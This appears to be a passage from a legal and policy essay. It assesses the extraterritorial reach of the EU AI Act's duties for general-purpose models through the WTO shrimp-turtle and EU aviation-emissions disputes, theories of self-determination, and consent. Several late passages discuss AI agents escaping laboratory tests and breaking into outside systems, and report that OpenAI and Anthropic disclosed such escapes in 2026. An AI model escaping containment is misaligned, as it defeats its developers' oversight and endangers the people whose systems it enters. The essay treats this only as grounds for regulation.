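South Korea's law is a less encouraging example for Kenya than it might seem. South Korea has its own AI developers, a well-funded ministry and enough customers that foreign companies respond to its government, so it can write a different law and learn from its mistakes. A lighter law would cost Kenya less to enforce, but it would give Kenyans no more influence over a developer in California.

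Small countries could gain some influence by acting together, and ITIF also recommends that they shape AI rules through regional cooperation. Suppose 20 countries each provide the hypothetical developer with 0.06 units of profit. Together they would provide 1.2 units, as much as South Korea, and could demand a representative or a translated risk assessment. But they would all have to agree on one set of conditions and be willing to lose the product if the developer refused. The African Union's experience suggests that this can be slow. Its members adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, but too few ratified it for it to take effect until 2023.

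## Earlier disputes over shrimp imports and aircraft emissions

A country with a small market can also challenge a larger country's rules before an international tribunal. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand did this in the 1990s, after the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it required. A later dispute began when the EU charged foreign airlines for emissions outside European airspace. In both cases, judges had to decide how far a government may use access to its market to change what people do abroad.

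### The American ban on shrimp

Shrimp trawlers often catch and drown sea turtles. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch that fits inside the net, lets most turtles escape. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use the device, or tow their nets for shorter periods, in certain waters. Two years later Congress passed Section 609, which bans imports of shrimp caught by methods that may harm turtles. A country could avoid the ban by getting certification from the US State Department, which usually required the country to make its own trawlers use the device.

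Import bans normally breach the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade in goods. Article XX allows exceptions, including one for conserving exhaustible natural resources. The panel that first heard the shrimp case thought that no exception could cover a rule that made market access depend on another government's policies. The WTO Appellate Body rejected that view on appeal in 1998. It reasoned that many measures permitted by Article XX may contain such a condition, so ruling out every measure that does would make most of the exceptions useless.

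The Appellate Body accepted that sea turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the ban was closely related to protecting them. It also found "a sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States, because the animals migrate and all five species occur in American waters. It left open whether a country could use Article XX to protect animals that never come near it.

The United States still lost because of how it had applied the ban. Article XX does not protect a measure if a government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries. American officials certified only countries with essentially the same programme as their own and ignored other ways of protecting turtles. They even rejected shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from the waters of an uncertified country, although this did not protect turtles. The Appellate Body said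 that a government may set a single standard for its own citizens, but may not use an embargo to impose it on other countries without considering their different conditions.

The United States had also treated some exporters much better than others. It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four Asian countries before the ban applied to them in May 1996. Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean received more technical help and had three years to introduce the device, while the rest had four months. India estimated that it alone had about 47,000 mechanised nets. Countries that applied for certification had no formal chance to answer objections, and officials who refused an application gave no reasons and allowed no appeal.

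### Why the revised ban passed

The United States kept Section 609 but rewrote the guidelines for applying it in 1999. A country could now qualify with a programme different from the American one if it was comparably effective. Officials had to explain a provisional refusal, suggest what the country could do about it and consider any further evidence. They also began to admit shrimp caught with the device in the waters of uncertified countries.

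Malaysia challenged the ban again, arguing that the United States was still setting the standard alone. It pointed out that Malaysian trawlers fished mainly for other species and caught shrimp by accident, so rules for shrimp trawlers did not suit its conditions. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, finding the new guidelines flexible enough to allow for such differences. Malaysia had not yet applied for certification, so nobody knew how US officials would treat its application.

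Malaysia also argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before restricting imports. The Appellate Body disagreed because that requirement would give every country in the negotiations a veto. The United States only had to make serious efforts in good faith to negotiate, comparable to those it had made in the Americas. It had since taken part in talks that produced a memorandum on turtles for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, which took effect in September 2001. The Appellate Body approved the ban only as long as such efforts continued.

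Malaysia objected that any government could offer to negotiate on its own standards, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those standards anyway. The requirement to keep negotiating reduces but does not remove this risk. The United States had a stronger position than Malaysia because its shrimp import ban was already in force when talks began and could stay in force throughout. The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's suggestion that the United States should do more than other countries because it had greater scientific, diplomatic and financial means. A fair procedure therefore gave weaker countries a hearing without correcting for the difference in market power.

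### Charging airlines for whole flights

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) limits emissions by requiring companies to hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They get some allowances free and can buy more from each other or from governments. In January 2012, the EU extended the system to every flight into or out of its territory, whichever country the airline came from.

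The airline had to cover emissions from the entire flight. Suppose a flight from San Francisco to Lisbon emitted 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 10 of them in EU airspace and the rest over North America and the Atlantic. The airline would have needed 200 allowances.

American airlines and their trade association challenged the extension in a British court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court upheld the extension in *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), reasoning that an aircraft at a European airport is physically in EU territory and fully subject to EU law. An airline comes under the scheme only because it chooses to fly there. The scheme does not apply to aircraft that merely cross European airspace.

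The judges said the EU could count emissions from the rest of the journey because it may require companies to meet its environmental standards as a condition of doing business on its territory. They also said EU law can apply to pollution that affects Europe even if it begins partly elsewhere. They added that the scheme treated European and foreign airlines alike and aimed to avoid charging them twice if another country had its own scheme.

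This is a territorial extension in Scott's sense, since landing triggers the duty but conduct abroad determines its size. The judgment supports the AI Act's approach, which sets conditions for a sale that depend on earlier work in another country. But the court's review was fairly lenient. It held that the EU was not bound by the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It asked only whether the EU had made a "manifest" error about the general principles of sovereignty over airspace and freedom of the high seas. An international court might have examined both questions more strictly.

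### The American response and the global scheme

The airlines had more success in Congress. The *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), which became law on 27 November 2012, required the Secretary of Transportation to bar American airlines from the European scheme if he found that doing so was in the public interest. A ban could have forced airlines to break either American or European law. The act did not itself ban participation, as the Environmental Defense Fund noted in *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*, and it also encouraged American officials to seek a worldwide solution.

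The EU had already announced a one-year postponement for international flights before President Obama signed the law, according to a statement by the House transport committee, *The "European Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act"*. The EU put the postponement into law in 2013 and later extended it. Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, reports that the scheme still covers only flights within the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

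In 2016 the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, agreed on a global scheme called CORSIA. It makes airlines offset some of their emissions above a baseline by paying for reductions elsewhere, but it does not limit total emissions from flying.

The EU's action probably helped bring about this agreement. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to deal with aviation emissions through ICAO. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, said the European scheme was the only thing that had led to serious discussions there after 15 years of inaction. It was writing before CORSIA existed, so its statement is evidence only about the talks. But the timing fits, since ICAO made much faster progress once airlines faced a charge they wanted to avoid.

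Airlines have drawn the opposite lesson. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents airlines, which would pay more under the European scheme. After the Commission again proposed a wider scheme in July 2026, IATA's *Statement on EU Commission Revision of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2026) called the proposal a repeat of "a historic error" that would cause conflict and slow the reduction of emissions. The events of 2012 justify the warning about conflict, but an agreement followed, which makes the claim about slower progress harder to accept.

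CORSIA is still much weaker than the rule the EU suspended. The campaigners' *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026) complains that the 126 countries participating from 2024 account for only 66% of global aviation emissions, and that ICAO's assembly did nothing to strengthen the scheme in 2025. The European scheme doesn't strictly limit aviation emissions either, because airlines that exceed their allocation can cover the difference with allowances from other industries. Sandbag's *Putting a seat belt on allowance use* (2026) notes that airlines have exceeded their allocation every year except 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic.

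The EU's unilateral action seems unlikely to have made CORSIA weaker, because countries that opposed a strong scheme would have opposed it in any negotiation. The EU's early retreat is a more plausible cause of CORSIA's weakness. The EU gave up much of the pressure on those countries to accept a stronger scheme when it suspended the charge on long-haul flights before there was an agreement. It could have threatened to restore the charge, but that threat was less believable after 2012.

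The Commission's new proposal reflects the same pressure. From 2029 it would cover departing flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, such as Istanbul and Dubai, but not flights to the United States or China, the two countries best able to retaliate. Lecca reports that the Commission had considered including all departing flights before it met opposition. The limit would treat all airlines on a route equally, but it is hard to justify on climate grounds, since airlines would pay a charge on flights to Dubai and none on longer flights to New York.

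ICAO (2026) objects that even this narrower extension would duplicate and undermine CORSIA. But EU law does not require the Commission to accept CORSIA unconditionally. According to *UN aviation agency urges EU not to expand ETS to international flights* (Lecca, 2026), the Commission had to report by July on whether CORSIA put a sufficient price on emissions. That seems a sensible way to treat an international agreement, because it lets the EU defer only to agreements that work.

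### Hadjiyianni on the lack of legal checks

The legal scholar Ioanna Hadjiyianni studied many such rules in a 2019 book on the EU as a global environmental regulator. According to a review by EU Law Live, she identifies problems of accountability, representation and justice when the EU makes access to its market depend on conduct abroad. The people affected did not choose the EU's lawmakers and may be unable to hold them accountable. The rules may also make poorer countries bear the costs of solving a problem they did little to cause.

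Hadjiyianni finds a "constraint deficit" in EU and WTO law. Both contain checks on behalf of other countries, but these are significantly less developed than the powers the law gives the EU. The gap is widest for questions of distribution, such as whether a rule places an unfair burden on a developing country or a vulnerable group.

The aviation judgment supports her finding, since the court confirmed a broad power and reviewed its limits only for manifest errors. *The Court of Justice of the European Union as a Transnational Actor* (Hadjiyianni, 2019) also discusses another example, the EU's restrictions on seal products. Inuit groups challenged the restrictions twice in the EU's courts and lost both times. They could not bring a case at the WTO, because only governments can. A person in Nairobi who objected to a European AI rule would face much the same difficulty.

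### A test for market-access rules

The two disputes suggest four conditions that a fair market-access rule should meet. No court applies all four as a single legal test, and the aviation case contributes less to some of them than the shrimp case does.

| Condition | Shrimp | Aircraft emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A real link to the territory | The turtles migrate through American waters | The aircraft lands in or takes off from the EU |
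| Notice and a hearing | Some countries had only four months to adapt, and none could appeal a refusal | Airlines had about three years' notice and could go to court |
| Acceptance of equivalent rules | From 1999, a different but comparably effective programme was enough | EU law aimed to avoid a double charge if another country had its own scheme |
| Readiness to give way to an agreement | The ban was lawful only while the United States kept negotiating in good faith | The EU suspended the charge during talks at ICAO |

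The AI Act meets the first condition for any model on sale in Europe, because the developer has chosen to enter the market and the people the safety duties protect live there. The copyright duty is more debatable, but copying a French newspaper's articles in Texas is like the part of a flight over the Atlantic, in that the EU can treat it as relevant to what it allows on its own territory.

A prototype that its developer never sells in Europe is more like an aircraft that passes overhead without landing. If an agent escaped during tests of such a prototype, the reasoning in the aviation case would not be enough to bring the developer under the Act.

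Developers also get a much better hearing than shrimp exporters did. They can contest the classification of their models, reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and challenge fines in court. American, Chinese and European companies all had a year after the Act entered into force before the duties for new models began, and another year before the Commission could fine them.

However, the WTO's requirement of a fair hearing protected countries, while the AI Act's procedures protect companies. The Act gives neither the American nor the Kenyan government a right to be heard before the Commission takes a decision that might change a product their citizens use. Kenyans also had no representatives of their own when experts drafted the code of practice. The Act therefore meets the second condition for developers but largely fails it for foreign publics.

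The Act lets each developer show that its own methods are adequate, even if they differ from the code's. It also judges the developer rather than the developer's country, so it avoids the mistake of the shrimp ban, which turned away properly caught shrimp because of where it came from. But the Act has no procedure for recognising another country's rules for general-purpose models as equivalent, so a Californian developer that has satisfied SB 53 must still satisfy the AI Office.

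The Commission could reduce this duplication without lowering its standards. For example, it could accept a risk assessment that a developer prepared under Californian law, if the assessment covered the same risks, but still insist on the code's shorter deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. Comparing rules one by one would fit the 2001 shrimp decision better than recognising or rejecting a whole law.

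The Act does worst on the fourth condition, because it has no provision for its duties on models to give way to an international agreement of similar strength. The EU has taken part in wider talks, and in 2024 it and the United States both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. But that convention sets general principles about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't replace detailed duties to test a frontier model or protect its weights.

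The shrimp decision suggests that the EU should keep offering to negotiate a treaty, including with countries that have no frontier developers, but it does not require the EU to wait for one that the United States may never accept. The EU could also promise to suspend overlapping duties once an agreement protects people about as well as those duties do. The aviation case is a warning against suspending them earlier merely because another government has threatened to retaliate.

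### Which trade agreements might cover AI models

It is unclear how far WTO law applies to AI models. Shrimp are goods, so the GATT clearly covered them. If an American developer sends a European customer a computer with a model installed, the computer is a good too. But most customers use models over the internet, which looks more like a service.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would then be the more relevant treaty. Its rules on market access and equal treatment depend on each member's commitments for each type of service, and most of the EU's commitments date from the 1990s. Those on computer services are broad, but a model that drafts contracts or gives medical advice might belong in another category. A tribunal would also have to decide whether a downloaded model is a good, a service or something the negotiators did not foresee.

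If the GATS did apply, the United States would still have to show that the EU had broken a commitment. The duties for models apply equally to European developers, so discrimination would be hard to prove. The EU could also rely on exceptions for public order, human health and the enforcement of other laws. These exceptions have an introductory clause much like the one in Article XX of the GATT, so the reasoning about unfair application in the shrimp case would probably apply to them too.

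Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should consider accepting other countries' equivalent regulations, which is close to the third condition of the test. But the agreement applies only to goods, so it might cover a robot with a built-in model but not the same model in the cloud.

Some of the EU's bilateral trade agreements, including those with Japan and the United Kingdom, restrict demands for access to software source code but make exceptions for regulators. The Commission can ask for both source code and a model's weights, but it is unsettled whether weights count as source code, since they come from training rather than from engineers writing them. American developers could not rely on those agreements for models they supply from the United States, which has no comparable agreement with the EU.

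Enforcement is uncertain too. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case undecided by appealing, unless both sides have agreed on another procedure.

Kenya could in principle bring a WTO complaint if the AI Act unfairly excluded a Kenyan developer. But WTO law does not require the EU to protect people outside its market, so it offers Kenyans no remedy if the Act's safety duties ignore dangers specific to Kenya.

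## Do such rules wrong the people whose developers they bind?

Some Americans would object to the AI Act even if it gave other countries a hearing and accepted equivalent rules, because they think only Americans should decide what is lawful in Texas. Evan Criddle, an American law professor, develops this objection into a claim about international law in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024). His argument would protect Kenyans and Europeans as much as Americans.

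### Criddle's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Every people has the right to decide the laws and institutions that govern it within its territory. The two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 give all peoples a right to self-determination, and a country's nationals together form a people.
2. A foreign state that makes law for conduct on that territory, without the people's agreement, dominates them.
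3. This is domination even if the foreign law is benevolent.
4. Such law is therefore wrongful unless the people has freely accepted its norms.

The third step comes from republican political theory, in which being free means having no master, so a slave with a kind owner is still unfree. Criddle thinks the same is true of peoples, and points out that colonial powers also claimed to be helping those they ruled. In his view, a foreign law can dominate people even if nobody enforces it abroad, because they may feel they have to obey it in case they ever travel to the country that made it.

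Criddle considers two other objections to foreign law and finds them weaker. One is based on state sovereignty, but the rule against intervention forbids coercing another state, and these laws mostly regulate private companies. The other is based on democracy, but human rights treaties give people a right to vote only in their own country. An American therefore has no individual right to a vote in Brussels. The right Criddle relies on belongs to Americans collectively.

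Criddle names EU law on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI as one example of unlawful extraterritoriality. The provision he cites covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU. He does not examine the duties for general-purpose models, and his detailed European example is the GDPR. But he counts any law that regulates conduct abroad as extraterritorial, even when the companies it regulates deliberately seek customers in the lawmaker's territory. That definition would cover some of the duties for models too, and it includes much of what Scott calls territorial extension.

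The argument is ambitious as an account of current law. Criddle acknowledges that international lawyers have not yet recognised this limit on lawmaking, and that some think self-determination has little clear meaning outside decolonisation. The moral argument could be right even if no court ever adopted the legal one.

### What Criddle would allow

Criddle accepts that a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, as long as they keep their political rights at home. If this also applies to companies, the EU could set rules for a data centre that the French developer Mistral ran in Texas, and Americans could not object on grounds of self-determination.

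He also allows foreign law to enforce norms that the people concerned have accepted by treaty or customary international law. For example, the United States may prosecute a Liberian for torture committed in Liberia. A state can also persuade other countries to adopt similar laws. California's SB 53 shows some American acceptance of safety frameworks and incident reports, though Californians cannot accept a norm for the whole country.

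Criddle prefers negotiation to unilateral law. He argues that powerful states would compromise more if they could not impose their own rules. The aviation dispute suggests the opposite, since talks on a global scheme sped up after the EU threatened to charge foreign airlines. Criddle could reply that an agreement reached under such a threat is not fully free, and he raises that doubt about weaker states.

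He also accepts rules confined to the regulator's own territory. The EU may ban imports of contaminated food and forbid companies in Europe to send personal data abroad, but it may not tell an American company how to handle data in America. By the same reasoning, the EU could refuse to admit a model that explains how to make nerve gas, but could not order a developer in Texas to leave chemistry papers out of the training data.

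That distinction is less clear in practice, because leaving out the papers may be the only reliable way to make the model acceptable. Criddle warns that the Brussels effect can turn even import rules into something close to foreign rule, and says the EU should work with other governments to meet their reasonable objections. But if the concern is who decides what happens in Texas, a rule's effects matter more than its wording. A ban on a dangerous product could change American training runs more than a direct order that the developer could satisfy with a separate European version.

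### Chander's reply

The customers also belong to a people with a right to govern itself. Criddle quotes Anupam Chander, who argued in *The Electronic Silk Road* (2013) that democracy supports applying a country's own law to foreign companies that serve its residents online, at least until those residents choose to accept foreign rules. If France could not do this, a U.S. decision to regulate AI lightly would also determine French customers' protections.

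Criddle argues that a state fails to respect another people's right to self-determination when it unilaterally extends its laws to companies operating abroad. That doesn't explain why the American choice should prevail when an American company sells to customers in France. Either people could complain that the other was deciding for it, and Chander is right that the French have the better claim to decide what companies sell to them.

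Some European rules go further than his principle justifies. It supports French control over the service that French residents receive, but it gives little reason for French voters to decide what the same company offers Americans. If they had that right, other countries could claim it too. In 2023 officials in Hong Kong sought an injunction against the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong" that would also have covered foreign internet platforms. Even if Hong Kong's residents had freely voted for such a ban, their vote would not have justified removing the song for listeners in Texas.

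### Whether selling in Europe amounts to consent

A developer can avoid the European duties by not selling in Europe, so its decision to sell there looks like consent. Ryngaert's doubt about whether airlines have a real choice applies to some developers more than others. The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections earns 12 of its 60 in worldwide profit in the EU, so it can refuse the European terms and keep 48. A developer that earned 54 of its 60 in Europe would keep only 6, so it could not realistically refuse.

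Whether the agreement is worth much depends on more than the size of the loss. Suppose the EU told the first developer that it could sell in Europe only if it stopped donating to political campaigns in Texas. The developer would lose the same 12 units by refusing, but the EU would be misusing its control of the market to decide something that is none of its business. A duty to test the product that Europeans will use is different, because the EU is entitled to keep an untested product out of its market. A developer that accepts this duty has made an ordinary commercial bargain and has little to complain about.

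Criddle partly agrees that it might be fair to apply a territory's law to a company that deliberately sought customers there, because the company had notice. But he thinks the regulating state must still respect the self-determination of the people of the company's home country, and that only those people can waive their right to make their own laws. OpenAI's directors answer to the company's owners and have no authority to give up a right that belongs to American voters, just as they could not sign away Texas's power to tax.

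This seems correct, but it shows only that the company's consent does not defeat the people's claim. Americans still need to show that the European rule takes something from them. It is hard to see what they would lose if, for example, a developer agreed to keep better records of its training runs.

### Whether a company's conduct is part of self-government

Suppose a chain of French hospitals refuses to buy any AI model its developer hasn't tested for hacking ability, and a developer in Texas runs the tests to win the contract. Few people would say the hospitals were governing Texans. The AI Act differs in that it binds every seller and the Commission can impose fines, but in both cases a company changes its conduct in America to win customers in Europe.

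Congress also keeps its powers. It could require stricter tests than the EU does, or forbid American companies to comply with a European duty, as it allowed the transport secretary to do in the aviation dispute. European law may make an American decision less effective, but does not prevent it.

Krisch (2022), in *Jurisdiction Unbound*, raises a further difficulty for theories that base jurisdiction on communities. He observes that corporations often do not "belong" to any community but themselves. A large developer may have shareholders, engineers and customers in dozens of countries, so its wishes are a poor guide to what any one people wants. This doesn't defeat Criddle's argument, because the right he describes is a people's right concerning the law on its territory, and a laboratory in San Francisco is on American territory whoever owns it.

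A better question is whether the foreign rule overrides a choice the people made. Criddle treats the gaps in American privacy law as political choices that the EU should respect, but he also notes that a federal privacy bill failed in 2022 partly because critics thought its protections were too weak. When a legislature wants a stricter law but cannot agree on one, the lack of a law is weak evidence of what the people have chosen. A foreign rule that fills such a gap interferes less with self-government than one that reverses a deliberate decision.

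Some gaps in regulation are deliberate. A people may leave companies free in order to encourage experiments, and that freedom achieves little if every large developer follows European rules at home. The complaint is therefore strongest when a foreign rule both reverses a decision the people actually made and changes what they get in their own country.

### Acting for common interests

Ryngaert offers a different defence of unilateral rules in *Whither Territoriality?*, suggesting that many EU measures could be an honest attempt to protect global public goods, such as a stable climate, when markets and treaties fail. Çapar (2022) explains in *Global regulatory competition on digital rights and data protection* that Ryngaert thinks unilateral action is justified if it serves the international community's common interests and not just the acting state's. Ryngaert calls this "selfless intervention".

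The AI Act only partly fits that description. Some of its safety duties help people everywhere, but it mainly aims to protect European interests.

Criddle has three replies to the argument from common interests. First, countries often disagree about how to balance a public good against other aims, such as economic growth, and the EU tends to act alone after failing to persuade other countries. Second, the benefits may go mainly to richer countries. Third, if the EU may make law for the world, China and Russia will claim the same power. This last reply is particularly relevant to AI, because if the Commission may demand access to a model's weights for the sake of global safety, a Chinese ministry could do so on the same grounds.

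Criddle lists Roger O'Keefe with Ryngaert among the supporters of extraterritorial law, but O'Keefe puts more weight on agreement between governments. In *Cooperative national regulation to secure transnational public goods*, O'Keefe (2022) concedes that some economically powerful states use the law of jurisdiction to regulate transnational business on their own terms, but points out that the same law helps states cooperate, especially through treaties that oblige each member to exercise jurisdiction. He thinks states mainly need the political will to make more such agreements. A treaty on AI could oblige every member to require secure testing from any developer within its reach. That would satisfy Criddle too, as long as the developer's country had freely joined.

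Without such a treaty, the states with the largest markets have the most influence. Krisch describes the result as a form of global governance, often an oligarchy, in which many states have a legal claim to regulate global business but only a few can make their rules effective. He wants new forms of accountability that protect self-government in weaker states. But a summary of his views, published on the legal blog Conflict of Laws, adds that broad jurisdiction sometimes helps people in those states hold multinational companies to account. They still depend on someone else to exercise that jurisdiction.

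In *The international law of jurisdiction* (2021), the Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni argues that capitalism and imperialism shaped the rules on jurisdiction, and that the spread of common legal standards has left countries of the Global South with less room to choose their own policies. On this view, formal equality between states hides the fact that some states usually write the law and others have to adapt to it.

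Chimni's criticism applies more easily to a rule that binds a Kenyan developer than to one that binds OpenAI, because the United States can retaliate against European rules. Criddle would say that this makes no difference, since powerful states can dominate one another too. But his argument compares a people subject to foreign law with a slave, who has no way of resisting the master. Americans have several ways of resisting the EU, so "domination" seems too strong a word for most of what the AI Act does to them. Kenyans have far fewer, so the same duty could wrong them more.

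### Danger that crosses a border

A people's right to govern itself does not include a right to endanger other peoples, who have the same right. International law already limits a state's control over its own industry in this way. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the United States. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another.

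Criddle accepts a broader form of this duty. States must take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory, including pollution, terrorism and cyberattacks, from causing significant harm abroad. They must also consult the countries at risk. But if the talks fail, he thinks the country where the danger originates may decide what to do, provided it takes the others' interests into account. The United States would therefore have the final say about an AI agent that might escape from a laboratory in California.

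That gives too much weight to the place where the danger begins. People whose hospital an agent can break into have at least as much reason to want a say over that agent as Americans have to want control over the laboratory. Criddle partly accepts this, writing that unilateral action is most defensible if the other state is unwilling or unable to control the harm. He still doubts that extraterritorial laws deter cyberattacks, since their own governments often protect hackers. This doubt applies less to AI developers, who have a reason to obey if they want European customers.

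The danger justifies only rules that would reduce it, and a small or speculative risk justifies less intrusive rules than a serious and well-documented risk does.

### Three duties

The AI Act's rules vary, and whether one wrongs the people whose developers it binds depends on what kind of rule it is. Three duties illustrate this, though the Act may not contain the third.

| Duty | Effect on Americans | What the duty protects | Strength of Americans' complaint |
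|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a model sold in France | Almost none | People at risk from a product on sale in Europe | Weak |
| Copyright policy for training in Texas | Probably a model trained on less material | European authors' and publishers' control over their work | Fairly strong if American law allows the copying |
| Containment of an unreleased model | Higher costs and perhaps slower research | People whose systems an escaped agent could enter | Weak against a duty to prevent escapes, stronger against detailed rules |

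A duty to send test results to the AI Office does not wrong Americans. Criddle's rule on imports probably permits it, since such a report resembles a safety certificate for a chemical. The work may take place in Texas, but it concerns a product that the company chose to sell in France, and Americans can still buy the same model. The duty could conflict with American law if the report contained information that American law keeps secret, but the code of practice already makes an exception for national security law.

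**The copyright policy.** If American law allows a developer to copy a French newspaper's articles for training, a European duty to respect the newspaper's reservation of rights reverses that choice for copying done in the United States. It also probably changes the model Americans use. The newspaper has a real interest in being paid, but losing that payment is not a danger like the one to the hospital. Criddle's exception for accepted norms doesn't help much either. The United States has joined the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, but the treaty does not contain the EU's rule on text and data mining.

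The EU could protect the newspaper less intrusively, for example by charging developers 2% of their European revenue and giving the money to European authors and publishers. The developer that earns 20 units in Europe would pay 0.4 and could keep training under American law. Newspapers that want to keep their articles out of models would still object, but a charge would respect both peoples' choices better than a duty that gives the European rule priority in Texas. Çapar similarly prefers mutual recognition of different laws to a single standard, because recognition leaves other peoples more autonomy.

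If the developer can cheaply train a separate version for Europe, the complaint largely disappears, because the developer accepts the European rule only for its European product and American customers can keep the version that American law allows. Few developers are likely to be able to do this.

The containment duty intrudes furthest into an American workplace, and it may apply to a model that is never sold. On Criddle's account, it is plainly extraterritorial. The company may sell an older model in France, but that is weak evidence that it consents to rules for all its experiments. If the duty is justified, it is because of the danger to outsiders, and the European sales only provide a way to enforce it.

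Some early twentieth-century lawyers who based jurisdiction mainly on territory accepted that a state could punish someone who fired a gun into its territory from across the border. An AI agent that escapes a laboratory in California and breaks into a server in Lyon is a similar case. But a containment duty applies before anything has crossed the border, so it is more like telling people in the next country how to store their guns. It needs a stronger justification, and the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 help provide one by showing that the danger is real.

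The EU could limit the intrusion by requiring companies to keep their agents out of other people's systems and to show that their precautions work, without prescribing how engineers in San Francisco arrange their test environments. If American law came to require equally good containment, the EU should accept compliance with that law instead. It is also fair to ask whether Europeans would tolerate the same demand from China about a laboratory in Paris. They might well accept a duty to prevent escapes, but probably not a Chinese inspector with access to the laboratory's weights.

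This limited containment duty would not wrong Americans. But the Commission can't rely on the moral case alone, because the Act may exempt tests of unreleased models. If European legislators want such a duty, they should consult the United States and then write it into the law.

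## Do such rules give the people at risk what consent would give them?

The danger to outsiders can justify making a developer contain its AI agents, but nobody has asked those outsiders whether they accept the risk that remains. A patient, by contrast, can refuse an operation or agree only on certain conditions, such as a local anaesthetic. The surgeon has to tell her about the risks first, and she can still change her mind on the day. Consent gives her these four protections, and a law could in principle give some of them to people who never consented.

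No law could do all four for each person individually. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people could veto a model, a single objection would stop it, no matter how many others wanted it. When a risk falls on everyone, each person can have at most a share in a collective decision, and others will sometimes outvote her.

### Refusing, setting conditions, being informed and withdrawing

The Commission can refuse a model on Europeans' behalf by keeping it off the European market. But an attacker can still use a copy sold elsewhere against Europeans, so they remain at risk unless the developer makes the model safer everywhere. Kenya's government can also exclude a model, but this gives it much less influence over the developer.

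A developer's compliance is no substitute for the agreement of the people at risk. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) criticize accounts of the Brussels effect for treating companies' adaptation to a market as moral approval of European law. This criticism is a little unfair to Bradford, who grants that companies would often prefer another rule, but Mei and Broyde are right to distinguish adaptation from approval.

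Mei and Broyde, who write about algorithms that American public bodies use, want to move the power to refuse them to a more local level. They would let institutions such as tribal governments and tenant councils reject these tools within their own domains. A tenant council could then refuse software that allocates flats, but this power would not keep out an escaped AI agent, which can break in without permission.

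Market-access rules are best at setting conditions. But European legislators didn't settle the most important condition, how much risk is acceptable, and the code of practice lets each company propose its own threshold. No public, in Europe or elsewhere, has decided what chance of a mass poisoning it would accept in return for a more useful chatbot.

Most of the information goes only to the AI Office, and the patients in Lisbon get a summary at most. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full public account of a model's hacking ability would help attackers. But informed consent requires informing the patients themselves about the risks, not just an office acting on their behalf.

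The Commission can also change its mind later and have a model withdrawn, except for copies people have already downloaded. People outside Europe can also lose a protection they would have liked to keep. When the EU suspended its charge on long-haul flights, it did not ask the people most exposed to climate change. If it repealed Article 55, the person in Nairobi would have no say in that either.

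### Deciding for the other 95%

About 450 million people live in the EU, roughly 5.5% of the world's population. About 360 million people could vote in the 2024 European election and about half did, so some 180 million people, or 2% of the world's population, elected the current European Parliament.

The United States has about 340 million inhabitants, or 4% of the world's population. If only the US government regulated American developers, 96% of the people at risk would live under governments with no influence over those developers. If the EU regulated them too, that share would fall only to about 90%, even though the number of people with an elected government to act for them would more than double.

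Suppose an AI model exposes everyone in the world to a one-in-100,000 chance of death each year. On average, it would kill 82,000 people a year. An EU safety rule that halved the risk everywhere would save 41,000 lives a year, 2,250 of them in the EU. About 95% of the benefit would go to people outside the EU, who had no vote on the rule.

Whether people outside Europe get the rule's protection depends on what the rule is worth to Europeans. Suppose the rule is expensive and European legislators count only European lives. If they would accept the cost only to save at least 3,000 lives, they will reject the rule, even though it would save more than 13 times that number worldwide. If they would accept the cost to save 2,000 lives, they will adopt the rule and also save 38,750 people elsewhere. The interests of those people make no difference to either decision.

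Benefiting from a rule is different from being represented in making it. People are represented if someone they can hold to account speaks for them. Europeans are represented in this sense when European rules are made, though imperfectly. A person in Nairobi is not, but she benefits when a developer applies European safeguards everywhere. If the developer applies them only in Europe, or if she faces a danger that Europeans don't, she isn't protected either.

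The Act's limits depend on location, while the right to vote depends mostly on citizenship. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the rule on AI output used in the EU exists partly to protect "persons located in the EU". That includes a Kenyan tourist in Lisbon, who can't vote there, but not a Portuguese emigrant in Nairobi, who can vote in European Parliament elections.

*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) objects more sharply that unelected European officials impose rules affecting Guatemala without democratic oversight. This is only partly right, because an elected parliament passed the Act that officials now apply, but Guatemalans elected none of these people. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, are also gaining influence without the participation of most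 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### How far Europeans themselves agreed

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the national governments approved it in May. The formal mandate was strong, but hardly anyone can have voted with the Act's special duties for general-purpose models in mind, because voters had elected that Parliament in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and the Commission's first proposal, in 2021, contained no such duties. The Parliament elected in 2024 had a chance to reconsider them when the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and left them unchanged, which is somewhat better evidence of public approval.

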